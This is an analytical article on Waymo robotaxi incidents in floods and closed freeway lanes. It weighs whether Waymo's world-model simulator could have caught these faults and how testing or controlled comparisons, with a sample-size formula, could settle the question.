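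Storms flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists a second car, disabled at another junction. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Five days later it paused the service again, this time before the rain arrived, after an agreement with the mayor (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

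The car on Oak Street made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio. It stopped, which is safer than driving into deep water but still caused a traffic jam. It may have stopped because of changes Waymo made after April, or the software may always have behaved this way on slower streets, since the May recall covered only faster roads.

### A flood in the simulator and a flood on the road

One of Waymo's February videos showed a simulated cul-de-sac, flooded and with furniture floating in it. Ten weeks later, a Waymo in San Antonio drove into a real flood. According to the recall report, the car detected the water, so its software had learned to recognize a flood, either from the world model or from something else. This counts against the simplest account of how the world model might have failed, which is that it didn't teach the software what a flood looks like.

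The failure was in the decision to keep going, and the simulator could have contributed to it in several ways. It may be unable to generate a flood's depth, which is what matters, since muddy water five centimetres deep can look exactly like water half a metre deep. As with snow, showing a flood in the images doesn't by itself make the simulated car stall or float. If simulated cars made it through every flood, reinforcement learning would reward them for carrying on.

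Waymo may instead have been able to generate a suitable flood but never tested the software on one. The published clip doesn't show that every new software version must pass a test in such a scene. The software on the road in April may also date from before Waymo had generated any floods for training.

Another possibility is a simulation-to-reality gap, in which the software handled generated floods well but not real ones. That would be the most serious finding for the world model, because more generated floods of the same kind wouldn't help.

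Or the engineers may have tested floods on the wrong kinds of road. A car that meets water in a cul-de-sac can stop, but stopping in the lane on a 40 mph road is itself dangerous, since the driver behind may not expect it. A car that handles the cul-de-sac perfectly could still slow down and carry on through the water on the faster road. This explanation fits well with the recall report, which limits the defect to faster roads but doesn't say what Waymo had tested.

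The hand-signal recall raises the same problem of choosing what to simulate. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that such situations are hard because driving is partly social and people improvise. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if that person isn't a police officer. Simulating an officer who faces the car and signals clearly would test neither case.

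The model may still have had some bearing on the failures. In February, Waymo presented it as a way to prepare cars for rare situations long before they meet them. Floods and closed lanes are easy to foresee and far more common than elephants. Whatever part the simulator played, Waymo's training and testing let these faults through, and let the closed-lane fault through again after a recall. That is evidence against a strong reading of the February claim.

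This list of failures is weaker evidence about whether the model helps at all. If engineers found a dangerous fault in simulation and fixed it before release, there was no incident and no recall. The public record contains only faults that weren't caught and fixed this way, so a list like this one would exist even if the simulator were very useful.

### Turning failures into tests

In July 2026, after the construction recall, a column in DoNews argued that people were asking too much of world models, because no simulator can list everything that will happen on a road. Familiar things such as cones, temporary signs and fast traffic keep combining in new ways. The column said a world model's value lies in how quickly it can turn a real failure into training material and tests, and that people were asking too little of it there. It didn't treat the recall as simply a defect in the world model.

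In the column's example, a company recreates an incident in which a car wrongly turned into a construction zone, then varies the speed, the position of the cones and the behaviour of nearby cars. It trains its software on those scenes and checks that the new version has learned about the general danger, not just the one incident. The column cites World Engine, a research system from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua University, which finds dangerous scenes in driving logs and varies them in the same way.

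The check also has to cover new faults. The column describes research from Tsinghua and the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training makes a car safer in some situations and less safe in others. Something similar may have happened on the freeway in May. Training software to avoid hazards in its own lane could make it more likely to move into the next one, even if cones have closed it. Waymo's report says that the software got these priorities wrong but doesn't explain how this happened.

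This argument fits Waymo's outer learning loop, which also starts from real failures. Tsui's slides list reducing the delay in learning from the latest driving data as one of three main challenges for Waymo's machine-learning systems.

But the freeway record suggests that fixing software quickly isn't enough. Waymo began installing new software 29 days after the seven cars drove between the cones, which is quick for a safety fix. The first of the autumn incidents came 98 days after freeway service resumed. Either the tests for the June software included too few kinds of closure, or the software passed them and still failed on the road. The remedy depends on which of the column's two causes applies. If the car doesn't detect the cones, it needs more realistic or more varied images, but if it detects them and drives through, it needs a different balance of penalties.

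It is also possible that the June fix worked fairly well. Waymo reported 13 cars entering construction zones in the spring and 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, but it hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, or how many closures they passed correctly. The failure rate fell by more than 80% if they passed five times as many in the autumn, but hardly changed if they passed the same number.

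### What would settle it

Waymo could answer much of this from records it presumably already has. The most useful record would be a list of which software versions were trained or tested with the world model, and from what date. For each recall, Waymo could add whether it had tested a similar scene beforehand and whether the software passed. A missing scene would suggest that the engineers chose their tests poorly, while a scene that the software passed in simulation but failed on the road would suggest a flaw in the simulator.

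Testing past software would be more direct. Engineers could run the 19 April version on flooded 40 mph roads in a simulator trained only on data from before that day. If the simulated car slowed and drove on, the simulator could have revealed the fault in advance. They could repeat this with the June software and closed lanes. Someone who doesn't know how the real incidents happened should choose the scenes, or the test will be too easy.

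Even that wouldn't show that training with generated scenes makes cars drive better. For that, Waymo would have to train two versions of the software that differ only in whether they practised in the world model, then compare how they respond to real events. The number of encounters needed with each version is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two versions' failure rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one version entered one closed lane in 100 and the other one in 200, Waymo would need to test each version at about 4,700 closures. Both versions could plan a path at the same closures while a safety driver controlled the car, so the worse version's mistakes wouldn't steer it into the roadworks. A large fleet might encounter that many lane closures fairly quickly, but it would take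 far longer to encounter that many floods and would never encounter that many elephants.
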